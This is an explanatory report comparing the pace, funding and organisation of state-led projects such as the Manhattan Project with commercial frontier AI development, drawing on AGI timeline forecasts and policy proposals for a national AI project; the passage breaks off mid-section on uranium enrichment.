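# Government-led scientific projects and commercial AI development: how their pace, funding and secrecy compare

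## What is being compared and how pace is measured

Governments have directed some of the largest technical projects in history. The United States built the first atomic bombs through the Manhattan Project during the Second World War and landed two astronauts on the Moon in 1969 through the Apollo programme. By contrast, a handful of companies direct the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and investors and customers pay for most of it. Anyone estimating when much more capable AI will arrive has reason to ask whether a government would develop it faster or slower than those companies, and past state projects are the obvious source of evidence.

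People make this comparison often and loosely. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, found that someone called for a "new Manhattan Project" almost every week, for causes that ranged from cancer to nutritional supplements. Most of these calls seem to mean little more than a large public budget. Measuring the pace of the historical cases requires establishing who ran the work and which start date to use, and both are harder to settle than they appear.

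### Who runs the work

In this report, a state-led project is one in which a government decides when work starts and stops and acquires the result, whoever does the work. In a government laboratory, the state employs the researchers and owns what they make. For example, engineers at the British Post Office, then a government department, designed and built the wartime codebreaking computer Colossus. A government can also set the goal and pay a contractor to do the work, as the American space agency NASA paid the aircraft maker Grumman to build the lunar lander. These contracts are often cost-plus, which means the government pays the contractor's costs plus a fee and so bears any overrun.

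A company may instead develop a product to its own plan and have a government as a customer. SpaceX flies cargo to the International Space Station for NASA this way, under fixed-price contracts in which NASA pays an agreed sum and SpaceX covers any cost overruns. The last type is the privately financed company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which raises its money from investors and customers, picks its own goals and keeps what it makes. Commercial development here means work that a company directs and that investors and customers mainly pay for. The boundary is not sharp, because a company with one government as nearly its only buyer can lose its whole programme when that government cancels an order, which puts it in much the same position as a contractor.

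The comparison also depends on who will use the result. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a Congressional Research Service report, compares the two projects with American energy research after the 1973 oil embargo. The government was the customer for both the bomb and the Moon landing, so the technology only had to work. New energy technology had to work, sell to private buyers and meet environmental goals, and these aims sometimes conflicted. A government that wanted advanced AI for its own military or scientific use would be closer to the Manhattan Project, while one that wanted AI to raise productivity across the economy would be closer to the energy programs, which have a much weaker reputation.

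Hardly any famous project is purely government-led or purely commercial. Wellerstein describes the bomb as the joint work of the military, the civilian government, industrial contractors and academic scientists, and considers all four necessary to the outcome. Even Los Alamos, the New Mexico weapons laboratory that people tend to picture as purely governmental, was run by the University of California under contract. Today's AI companies are also mixed, though less so, because they sell to governments and build on decades of research partly funded by public grants. The practical way to classify a project is by who has the power to stop it. For the bomb that was the president, and for a frontier AI company in 2026 it is mostly the company's management and the people who finance it.

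A state-led AI project would probably be a mixture as well. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, reports forecasts from six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They considered AIR-10, an AI system that speeds up the work of leading AI research teams tenfold. If someone in the United States builds the first AIR-10 by 2035, the participants gave a 34 percent chance that a US government-led project builds and acquires it. That figure comprises a government-led consortium (14 percent), a single private contractor (9), a government laboratory (4), a nationalised company (4) and legal compulsion of a private company (3). The government laboratory, the form that "Manhattan Project" brings to mind, accounts for only about an eighth of the 34 percent. In most of the other forms, the staff of existing companies would presumably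 keep doing the work under government control.

### When the clock starts

Historians and forecasters can time a project from at least three dates. One is the proof of principle, when someone first demonstrates that the thing is possible. Another is the first serious money, when a funder commits enough to pay for more than exploratory study. A third is the go decision, when a government, or whoever is in charge, grants full-scale funding and authority.

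The measured pace of the atomic bomb project depends heavily on the starting point chosen. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann obtained the evidence for nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in Berlin in December 1938. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt about its military uses. A small Uranium Committee followed but, by Wellerstein's account, got little done for several years. Encouraging calculations from Britain then led the Americans to expand the work. Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the first test took place in July 1945.

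| Starting point | Date for the atomic bomb | Time to the July 1945 test |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of principle | December 1938 | 6 years 7 months |
| First serious money | January 1942 | 3 years 6 months |
| Go decision | December 1942 | 2 years 7 months |

The same project took about six and a half years or about three, depending on how it is measured. The middle row is also a judgement call, because counting the Uranium Committee's small budget as serious funding brings the figure closer to six years.

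These ways of timing a project answer different questions, so none of them is the correct one. Timing from proof of principle includes the years in which the state hesitated, which is fair if the question is how long a government takes to develop a new technology from nothing. Timing from the go decision leaves those years out. It also tends to make state-led projects look faster, since governments seldom grant full authority to an idea that still looks hopeless, and by the time they do, other people (here, the British) may have done some of the hard thinking. Still, the go decision is the closest match if the question is what would happen if a government took over AI work that was already well advanced. That comparison holds only to the extent that the remaining problems in AI resemble those of 1942, when most of the work left was engineering and construction.

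Commercial development is harder to time because it usually has no go decision. Companies raise money in rounds and expand the effort as results come in. For present-day AI, proof of principle could be 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, or 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Microsoft's billion-dollar investment in OpenAI in 2019 is a reasonable candidate for first serious money. Timing the bomb from December 1942 and AI from 2012 makes the state look quick because of the dates chosen.

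### AGI, frontier models and computing power

The end point is also harder to define for AI than for a bomb, which either explodes or doesn't. The usual goal in AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, but definitions vary by source. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines it more narrowly as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. That leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most jobs. By this standard, Mollick judged Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, to be "almost" AGI, though it still fell well behind people at many tasks. The same model would be much further from AGI under a definition that included whole jobs.

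A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Developers make such models by training. They start with a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and have it predict the next piece of text over and over, shifting the parameters a little after each error. Later stages reward the model for completing tasks correctly. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the text-prediction stage there is a common rule of thumb:

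C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies seldom publish the training compute of their newest models, but extrapolating the long-run trend gives around 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026.

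More training compute has tended to give more capable models because it allows a bigger network, which can represent finer patterns, and more data from which to learn them. The relation is surprisingly regular. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that prediction error falls roughly as compute raised to a small negative power, about −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 percent. Small drops in error have gone along with large gains in what models can do. This regularity explains why money and chips matter so much in any comparison between states and companies. Better methods matter too, since they get more out of the same compute. These methods come from researchers, experiments and, increasingly, AI itself.

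### Commercial AI in December 2026

The most widely quoted measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled contractors on a set of mostly software tasks, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time people needed. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's time horizon. It measures how difficult a task the model can complete, not how long the model takes to do it. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Because the contractors start without background knowledge of the tasks, a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and an experienced employee might need less time.

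Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead commercial AI development. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when these and four other models were tried on Epoch's own work, none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, on 206 professional tasks, and describes Google's Gemini 4 Neon as much improved but overrated. According to METR's latest measurements, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish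 a Week's Worth of Human Work*). People's times on the newer tasks are mostly estimates, and the models did worse where success depended on judgement. Inside OpenAI, agents finish 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Companies also have frontier models that the public does not see, and METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a risk study described in its *Progress Report* (2026).

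### Why a forecaster should care who builds it

Most forecasts of advanced AI extend a trend from these companies. If the length of task a model can manage doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold a year. Successors to a model that can manage a working week today would then manage ten weeks at the end of 2027 and about two working years at the end of 2028. The essay *METR Time Horizons* extrapolated from an earlier tenfold annual rise to a median forecast of three years until AGI, but it predicted slower growth once companies were spending a sizeable share of their compute on reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training.

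More elaborate forecasts have the same foundation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draws on METR's time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers inside AI companies, and those companies' revenue (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In November the group moved its dates forward, and it now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). It defines that milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI.

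METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) prompted this comparison. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

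These forecasts all assume that the developer stays the same. Revenue is a poor measure of progress for a project that sells nothing, and a milestone defined by whom a company would dismiss has no obvious meaning in a government laboratory. Lifland and colleagues make their forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, but that does not necessarily rule out a government takeover, which its supporters would expect to speed up development.

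Fairly modest changes in pace shift forecast dates a good deal. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own earlier scenario, in which AI went from automating all coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) during 2027. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted rate, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the same transition would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. A change of developer that altered the pace by a third in either direction would matter about as much as many of the disputes over how to interpret the benchmarks.

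Some of those disputes are large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark trend with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's models could handle in practice, and 41 times longer than Google's could. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead, so the gap at the leading company could be smaller. But if Naam is broadly right, AGI is further away than the trend suggests, and a government has more time to step in before it arrives. The assumption that the developer stays the same becomes less safe as forecasts get longer. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's participants were far from sure how often it would fail, and their average 90 percent interval for a state-led project ran from 11 to 61 percent.

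## Three views on whether a state project would be faster

Writers on AI policy disagree about how a government takeover would affect the pace of AI development. Some expect the state to go faster because it could use every company's chips for one goal. Others think competing companies are faster than any single project could be. A third group doubts that the atomic bomb or the Moon landing is any guide to AI. Hardly any of these writers treat speed as the main question. Most care more about security, safety or who ends up with power, so a forecaster has to find their views on speed within arguments about other subjects.

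### The case for a state project

The best-known statement of the case is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay series Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project running by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expects it to look more like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than like nationalisation. It might be a joint venture between the government, the big cloud providers and the leading AI companies, which would merge more or less voluntarily. The project would still be state-led if the government controlled the work and its results.

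The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, made a similar proposal. The first recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report. The USCC wanted Congress to allow and fund multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give a "DX rating" to the goods that AI development needs. DX is the highest priority rating for US defence orders, and suppliers must put DX-rated orders ahead of lower-rated and ordinary ones.

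Aschenbrenner and the commissioners don't set out an argument about speed step by step, but their proposals rest on one.

The argument that a state project would be faster starts with pooling compute. Several companies own large stocks of AI chips and use them to train rival models that do much the same things. A merged project could train a bigger model than any of them could alone, or run more experiments at once, and its researchers would not repeat work that a competitor had already done in private. If three companies had equal amounts of compute, pooling would triple what is available for a single training run, which by OpenAI's 2020 scaling relation would cut prediction error by about 5 percent. That improvement matters more than its size suggests, but it happens only once, because a project that already has every company's chips has to wait for factories to make more. The argument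 for pooling gets stronger as AI takes over more of the research, because the chips then also run the AI systems that do the research. Aschenbrenner pictures the project running a hundred million AGIs that make a decade's progress in a year.

A government also has powers over suppliers that companies lack. A company that wants a very large data centre has to queue for transformers, turbines and a grid connection, or outbid the other buyers. The state can order suppliers to serve its project first. Aschenbrenner goes further and imagines Congress spending trillions of dollars on chips and power, with the economy on a wartime footing to make hundreds of millions of chips. He takes as his precedent the spring of 2020, when Congress responded to Covid by appropriating more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks.

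The power to spend looks more useful here than the power to set priorities. A priority rating moves the project ahead of other buyers in the queue, but it doesn't increase the supply of transformers, at least not soon. If AI companies already get near the front by paying more than everyone else, the rating saves little time. A rating for goods also can't replace a missing permit, so a project held up by permits would need other legal powers, which the USCC's recommendation does not mention.

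A state project could also be faster because it would have a single goal. Companies have to use some of their chips and staff to earn money, or to persuade investors that they will. A project whose only customer is the government could put nearly everything into reaching AGI. In Aschenbrenner's version, the core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site and stops worrying about products. This focus is a real advantage, but customers also pay for the chips. A government that stopped serving them would have to replace the revenue, and it would lose what developers learn from seeing millions of people use their models.

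Despite these premises, Aschenbrenner expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". The chapter's account of the bomb supports this. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and Szilard thought official sluggishness had delayed the project by at least a year. Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a state project are that companies can't protect their models from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command anything so powerful. One of the decisions in the chapter is whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements look ambiguous, so part of the attraction is that a government with a secure lead could slow down at the right moment. Aschenbrenner also wants the government to start a couple of years early, so it has time to improve security, brief officials and build a merged laboratory that works. If preparation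 takes that long, the switching delay could be substantial, depending on how much the companies get done in the meantime.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) developed Aschenbrenner's idea into a scenario and listed what a "US National Project" would have to get right, including staying ahead of other countries and reaching advanced capabilities despite possible limits in hardware or software. They treat speed as something the project would have to achieve, which seems right. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, and they consider the project unacceptably dangerous. Their objection doesn't depend on the project being slow, and a fast one would, if anything, worry them more.

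### The case for competing companies

The most careful discussion of the other side is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 research note updated in March 2025. It asks whether one project would be better than several, which is not quite the same as whether a government would be faster than companies. A government could contract with three rival companies and make them compete, which the USCC's wording would allow, and companies could merge without government involvement. Arguments from competition count against a monopoly, whoever owns it. But a government that keeps its contractors in competition gives up most of the benefit of pooling chips, since a chip can't work for two rivals at once. Supporters of a state project therefore have to choose how much competition and how much pooling they want.

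Forethought accepts that pooling would by itself speed up American development, but lists several things that could cancel the gain. A central project would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer projects could mean less innovation. China might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips come from. Forethought doesn't quantify any of this and says the net effect isn't obvious.

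Much of the argument that companies would be faster is about management. The pace of an AI project depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to promote, which line of research to drop, how to find the fault in a failing training run and when to tidy up old code. Two teams with identical chips can therefore move at very different speeds. When several teams compete, the result arrives as soon as the best team reaches it, whereas a single state project depends on how good its one team happens to be.

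To see how much this could matter, suppose that a team one standard deviation better than average works 1.5 times as fast as the average team, and that team quality follows a bell curve. The best of three independent teams will typically be about 0.85 standard deviations above average, which makes it 1.5^0.85 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. With five teams the figure is about 1.6. A single project of average quality would need to gain that much from pooled chips just to match the fastest team. The result depends heavily on the assumed factor of 1.5. If the factor is only 1.1, the best of three teams is just 8 percent faster than average, and pooling would easily make up the difference.

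One good reply to this is that a government wouldn't pick its managers at random and could put the leading company in charge. That helps, but the government has to choose once and live with the choice, and it isn't clear which company it should choose when models from Anthropic and OpenAI are both at the top of Epoch AI's index. The other good reply is that a big enough advantage in compute outweighs good management. This is surely true at some ratio, but whether a government could reach that ratio depends on the chips it could get, so we can't settle it with general arguments about bureaucracy.

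The next part of the case is that companies have plenty of capital. In 1942 only a state could have paid for the bomb. Companies now invest on a very large scale. Flynn (2026) told a Senate committee in June that the 80 members of ITI, a technology trade body, were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States, in everything from chip factories to applications. Not all of that goes into frontier models, and investors can lose confidence in a way that a wartime government doesn't, but it is hard to argue that AI lacks funds.

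Forethought also argues that rising costs needn't make companies merge into one. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of developing it, two companies can split the market and both make money. More generally, a market with total revenue R has room for n equal companies as long as R is greater than n times the cost of one project, so higher costs make n smaller.

Competition also limits the damage from mistakes. If the leading company loses a year on the wrong method, a rival overtakes it and the field may lose only a few months, whereas the same mistake by a single project delays everyone by the full year. Even Aschenbrenner says that the competence of the state project may be the most important thing still undecided. A large project can guard against such mistakes by running rival teams internally, and the Manhattan Project did produce two types of bomb. Those teams would still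 share a boss, and a researcher whose idea the boss rejected would have no competitor to take it to. A single project therefore has a wider range of possible completion dates, even if its average date is the same.

Forethought also argues that centralising in the United States could make China speed up. If centralising saves the United States six months and the Chinese response saves China six months, the American lead stays the same. Forethought's best guess is that China would centralise its own work and try harder to steal American models, so the project would do little to raise the chance that the United States gets there first. It says this guess could be wrong if China doesn't have enough chips to respond or if the American merger goes surprisingly well.

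China may also not be in this race. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and are more interested in putting AI to use. If he is right, China has more room to speed up, but its leaders may see less reason to.

Forethought's argument is about which country reaches AGI first. If China responded to a state project and both countries saved six months, neither would gain on the other, but AGI would come six months earlier. Someone could therefore agree with Forethought that a state project is pointless as a way of beating China and still expect AGI sooner because of it.

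Forethought calls the merits of centralising "very unclear" but thinks it would probably be bad on balance, because one project would concentrate too much power. That conclusion has little to do with pace. The claim that companies are faster therefore rests on plausible mechanisms whose effects nobody in this debate has measured, and much the same is true of the case for a state project.

### The case against using the bomb as a guide

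Historical evidence might settle the matter, if it applies to AI. Martin and Halina (2019), a historian and a philosopher of science, argued in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that it mostly doesn't. They noted that people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI cite a famous success to support their case without checking whether the conditions for that success are present. Some of the differences they found have held up better than others.

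They first compared the state of the science. By 1942 the bomb's designers could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and they needed very little new physics. AI has no comparable theory, because nobody understands the principles behind intelligence in animals or machines. That is still true in 2026, but it matters less than it seemed to in 2019. Nobody could have designed a bomb without understanding fission, but companies have kept improving their models for years without understanding intelligence, by adding compute and trying things out.

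The bomb was also a well-defined problem. Separating enough uranium-235 and making plutonium detonate properly were extremely difficult, but everyone knew what the tasks were, and after the first test everyone knew they had succeeded. Martin and Halina pointed out that there is no such agreement about AGI, and definitions still differ. Mollick's covers only computer work, while the USCC's requires a system that would beat the best human minds at every task. A project using the USCC's definition could run for years after one using Mollick's had finished, which would make their pace hard to compare.

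Their point about people also still holds. Many of the world's leading physicists had fled to the United States in the 1930s, and the war let the government put nearly all the relevant experts to work on one thing. AI researchers work for rival companies, and a peacetime government can't conscript them. But they are concentrated in a few companies, so merging those companies would bring most of them together. They might not stay, particularly if the new job meant security vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, all of which Aschenbrenner thinks necessary.

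The argument about money is now out of date. Martin and Halina put the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $30 billion in 2019 prices and doubted that a single AI project would see spending on that scale. They noted that Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993 when its cost reached $12 billion. Companies have since raised far more than either sum, so the state no longer has the funding advantage it had in 1942.

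Finally, fear of a German bomb drove the scientists. Germany was nowhere near a working weapon, but the Allies didn't know that. China has the same role in Aschenbrenner's chapter and the USCC's report. As in 1942, officials' beliefs about the rival will affect the effort more than the rival's actions.

Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison. It began in the private sector, grew piecemeal, and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. If AI is like that, there may be no clear end point for measuring who is faster. Their argument shows that the Manhattan Project had unusually good conditions, so forecasters shouldn't expect state projects in general to match its speed. But it doesn't show that companies would do better, since they also lack a theory of intelligence and an agreed definition of the goal.

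### Is AGI now a matter of funding?

The differences that Martin and Halina describe could disappear as the field matures. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone would notice this change. Their central idea is a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend it on. Ten years later physicists had broken the problem into pieces such as enrichment and metallurgy, so more money could speed up the work. Levin and Maas call this later stage the "runway", when a project the size of the Manhattan Project could solve within several years a problem that would otherwise take a decade or more.

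In 2020 they thought AI was most likely approaching the runway but needed more basic research first. They allowed that AI might already be on the runway, if making existing models bigger turned out to be enough. They also allowed that there might be no runway, because AGI would come suddenly from one last theoretical discovery that large budgets could do little to speed up. They offered six deliberately rough signals for telling where the field stands. The table applies them to AI at the end of 2026.

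| Signal | What it asks | December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-problems | Is there a list of problems that together add up to AGI? | Developers know many of their models' weaknesses but share no list and no end point | Partly |
| Production function | How much progress does a given amount of compute or data buy? | Well known for prediction error, poorly known for useful work | Partly |
| Capital | Does progress depend more on equipment than on rare insights? | Companies spend heavily on chips, and AI does some of the research | Largely |
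| Parallel approaches | Are there several ways round each obstacle? | Several strong teams, but with similar methods | Partly |
| Feedback | Can developers test ideas quickly? | Quickly for software, slowly for very large training runs and months-long tasks | Partly |
| Behaviour | Do companies and governments act as if a sprint would work? | Companies do, governments mostly don't | Companies only |

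The production function is probably the most important of the doubtful rows. If a government knew exactly what it would get from ten times the compute, it could decide rationally whether to pay for it. It can predict how much prediction error would fall, but how much useful work would result is much less certain. Naam found such a large gap between METR's trend and real work that nobody can say whether AGI is one more round of scaling away or several.

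The evidence on capital is clearer. Levin and Maas observed that hiring twice as many brilliant researchers doesn't produce twice as many discoveries, whereas compute can grow with the budget. AI agents now finish some research tasks without human help, so compute has begun to substitute for researchers. Models still do worst at tasks that need judgement, and those tasks may determine how fast research moves.

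The behaviour of companies has changed most since 2020, when no AI laboratory had even a multibillion-dollar annual budget and GPT-3, the most striking language model of the day, cost an estimated $12 million to train. Levin and Maas reasoned that if anyone could make a convincing case that AGI was within reach, rich technology companies would be investing far more heavily. By that reasoning, today's spending is evidence that AI has reached the runway, but not proof, because companies can profit from models that fall well short of AGI and investors can be wrong. Governments can be wrong too. Levin and Maas cite the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the American defence research agency DARPA began in 1983, long before the field was ready.

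On balance, AI meets a good deal of the test in 2026, up from very little in 2020, but this supports the case for a state project less than it would have then. Levin and Maas envisaged a government bringing 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which they considered beyond the private sector. The Manhattan and Apollo projects each took about 0.4 percent of American GDP at their peak, equivalent to some $80 billion a year in 2020, which was far more than AI laboratories were spending at the time. If companies now spent a hypothetical $300 billion a year on frontier AI, ten times as much would be $3 trillion, or about a tenth of American GDP and around 25 times the share that the bomb or the Moon landing took. Aschenbrenner, who talks of trillions, would not find this absurd, but it would need a government response as large as the one to Covid, and for longer. If AI is on the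 runway, companies have already begun the large-scale push, and a government could only add to it.

### Who has changed position

The USCC now says little publicly about AGI. The public part of its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* contains no AGI programme. Its AI recommendations are mainly for tighter control of chips, including tracking technology and a rule that Chinese users may rent the most powerful exportable chips through the cloud but not buy them. One recommendation on advanced technology competition is classified and may include an AGI programme. *Two Loops*, a staff paper from March 2026, still quoted the 2024 definition of AGI, but it focused on the risk that China could gain an industrial advantage by using open models widely in its factories, even without the best chips.

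The *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published in November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to finished models. The report's AI proposals include security reviews for Chinese open models in sensitive American uses, according to Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language news summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). Exporters of advanced chips to China would also have to certify that their sales don't use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The summary mentions no AGI programme.

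None of this amounts to a retraction. The chair and vice-chair in 2026, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, both voted for the AGI programme as commissioners in 2024. The USCC is also still interested in state-led projects. Its 2025 list calls for a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, and for a government-owned, contractor-run factory that would concentrate on drones the military could field within 12 to 24 months. Perhaps the commissioners saw companies racing towards AGI without being told to, and turned to problems that the market wasn't solving. This is a guess, and the idea may simply have lost political support. At least one prominent Republican prefers companies. In a newspaper article, *Trump sees the China threat*, Congressman Babin (2026) argues that the race with China depends on good policy and not on government control.

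Forethought kept its verdict of "very unclear" when it updated its note in 2025. Aschenbrenner's prediction could still come true, since it allows until 2028 for the project to begin. Some government behaviour fits it. The USCC's bulletin of 10 November 2026 reports that China has proposed rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models, the sort of nationalistic turn that Levin and Maas suggested watching for. They also warned that once one state thinks it can sprint to AGI, it will assume that its rival can too, and may start before it is sure. Export rules fall far short of a sprint, but a state could begin one with little warning.

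### Five questions of fact

Much of the disagreement turns on matters that evidence can help to settle:

1. **The record of state projects.** Supporters of a state project cite the bomb and the Moon landing. Those cases count for much less if most large state projects ran late or failed.
2. **Direct contests.** Sometimes public and private teams have pursued the same goal at the same time. These cases test the claim about competition and management more fairly than a comparison of unrelated projects.
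3. **Computing power.** Pooling only helps if a government could gather far more compute than the leading company will have anyway. Epoch AI has estimated how large a national project's training run could be.
4. **Secrecy.** Aschenbrenner wants a locked-down project to protect the American lead. The same restrictions could slow the researchers down, and rivals may learn the secrets regardless.
5. **The time a takeover would cost.** Merging companies, vetting staff and writing contracts all take time, and a project that is faster once it is running may still finish later. State AI programmes so far give some idea of how quickly governments get going.

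## How long large state projects took, and which ones failed

The American government took a little over three years to decide whether and how to build an atomic bomb, and then two years and seven months to build one. Any government that wants a state AI project has to go through a similar period of decision, which was slow for the bomb even with a war under way in Europe. People who want such a project usually have the construction period in mind.

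### Three years of deciding

For its first year or so, the Manhattan Project was hardly a state project. Roosevelt set up the Uranium Committee in October 1939 under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. Its first report recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide, and the first government money, $6,000 for Fermi's research, arrived in February 1940. University laboratories did most of the fission research in 1939 and 1940, mainly with money from private foundations, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), the Energy Department's official history.

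In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, took less than ten minutes to persuade Roosevelt to create a National Defense Research Committee. Bush ran the committee, which took over the uranium work. This gave the physicists better access to money, but Bush still had no strong reason to spend it on uranium. In 1941 he twice asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the research would be useful in the coming war, and both answers disappointed him. The first panel, led by the physicist Arthur Compton, reported in May that a bomb could not be ready before 1945. It discussed only a bomb that used slow neutrons, which would probably have blown itself apart before much of the uranium had reacted.

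A draft British report changed Bush's mind in July 1941. It came from the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists whom the British government had asked to study the question. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions easily, would make an enormous explosion with fast neutrons. It also thought that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb and that one could be ready in about two years. In October Bush took these findings to Roosevelt, who told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, officials concluded late that year that the chance of a bomb justified an "all out" effort and that the existing uranium section "was not properly organized" for one.

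Getting organised took most of 1942. Bush moved the work out of the research committee, put a chemical engineer from Standard Oil in charge of engineering studies, and brought in the Army to build the plants. The first Army officer in charge, Colonel James Marshall, knew no nuclear physics and put off buying a good site in Tennessee despite pressure from the scientists. Leslie Groves replaced him as overall head on 17 September. Within two days Groves had acted to obtain the site and secured a higher priority rating for materials. The handover to the Army seems to have delayed the work by a few months, and much of the recovery came from replacing one manager, which fits the argument that management has a large effect on pace.

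Groves reported to a small committee with members from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office, and he let industrial firms build and run most of the plants. On 1 December 1942 he told the chemical company DuPont to start design and construction for plutonium production. Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day. DuPont's managers had warned that plutonium might be available in quantity by 1945 at best, and they thought even this was unlikely. Roosevelt gave his final approval on 28 December. By June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people. It carried out the first test on 16 July 1945.

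### The date held and the cost did not

Whether the atomic bomb was late depends on which forecast is used. The MAUD report implied a bomb in mid-1943. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that one was possible in 1944. By December he had moved the date to the first half of 1945, and the test came about two weeks after that period ended. The National Academy of Sciences panel that had disappointed Bush correctly predicted 1945, though partly for the wrong reasons.

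The Manhattan Project missed its production target by more than its target date. Bush's December plan called for enough material for six bombs by mid-1945. A cost study by the Brookings think tank lists four bombs, including the test device and one the Army never used.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the original estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In December 1942 Bush's figure was $400 million, and the final bill was roughly $2 billion. His last forecast was therefore nearly right about the date but too low on cost by a factor of five. This pattern is roughly what one should expect from a crash programme, a state project given priority over other uses of money, people and materials to save time. When something went wrong, Groves could spend more instead of waiting. Few peacetime managers could do this, and wartime secrecy helped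 him, since most of Congress did not know what it was paying for.

Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, found that more than 80 percent of the project's spending went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state, the sites that made the uranium-235 and plutonium. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bomb, received only 4 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the total was for plant, which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other one-off purchases. He also argues that Germany's scientists were not very far behind in their understanding, but that Germany never got as far as an industrial programme. On this account, the American government sped up the project mainly by turning a laboratory result into factories very quickly, and it's much less clear that it sped up the underlying discoveries.

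### How parallel routes buy time

Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. The rest is nearly all uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only slightly heavier, so separating the two is very hard. In May 1942 Bush's advisers had four ways of getting bomb material:

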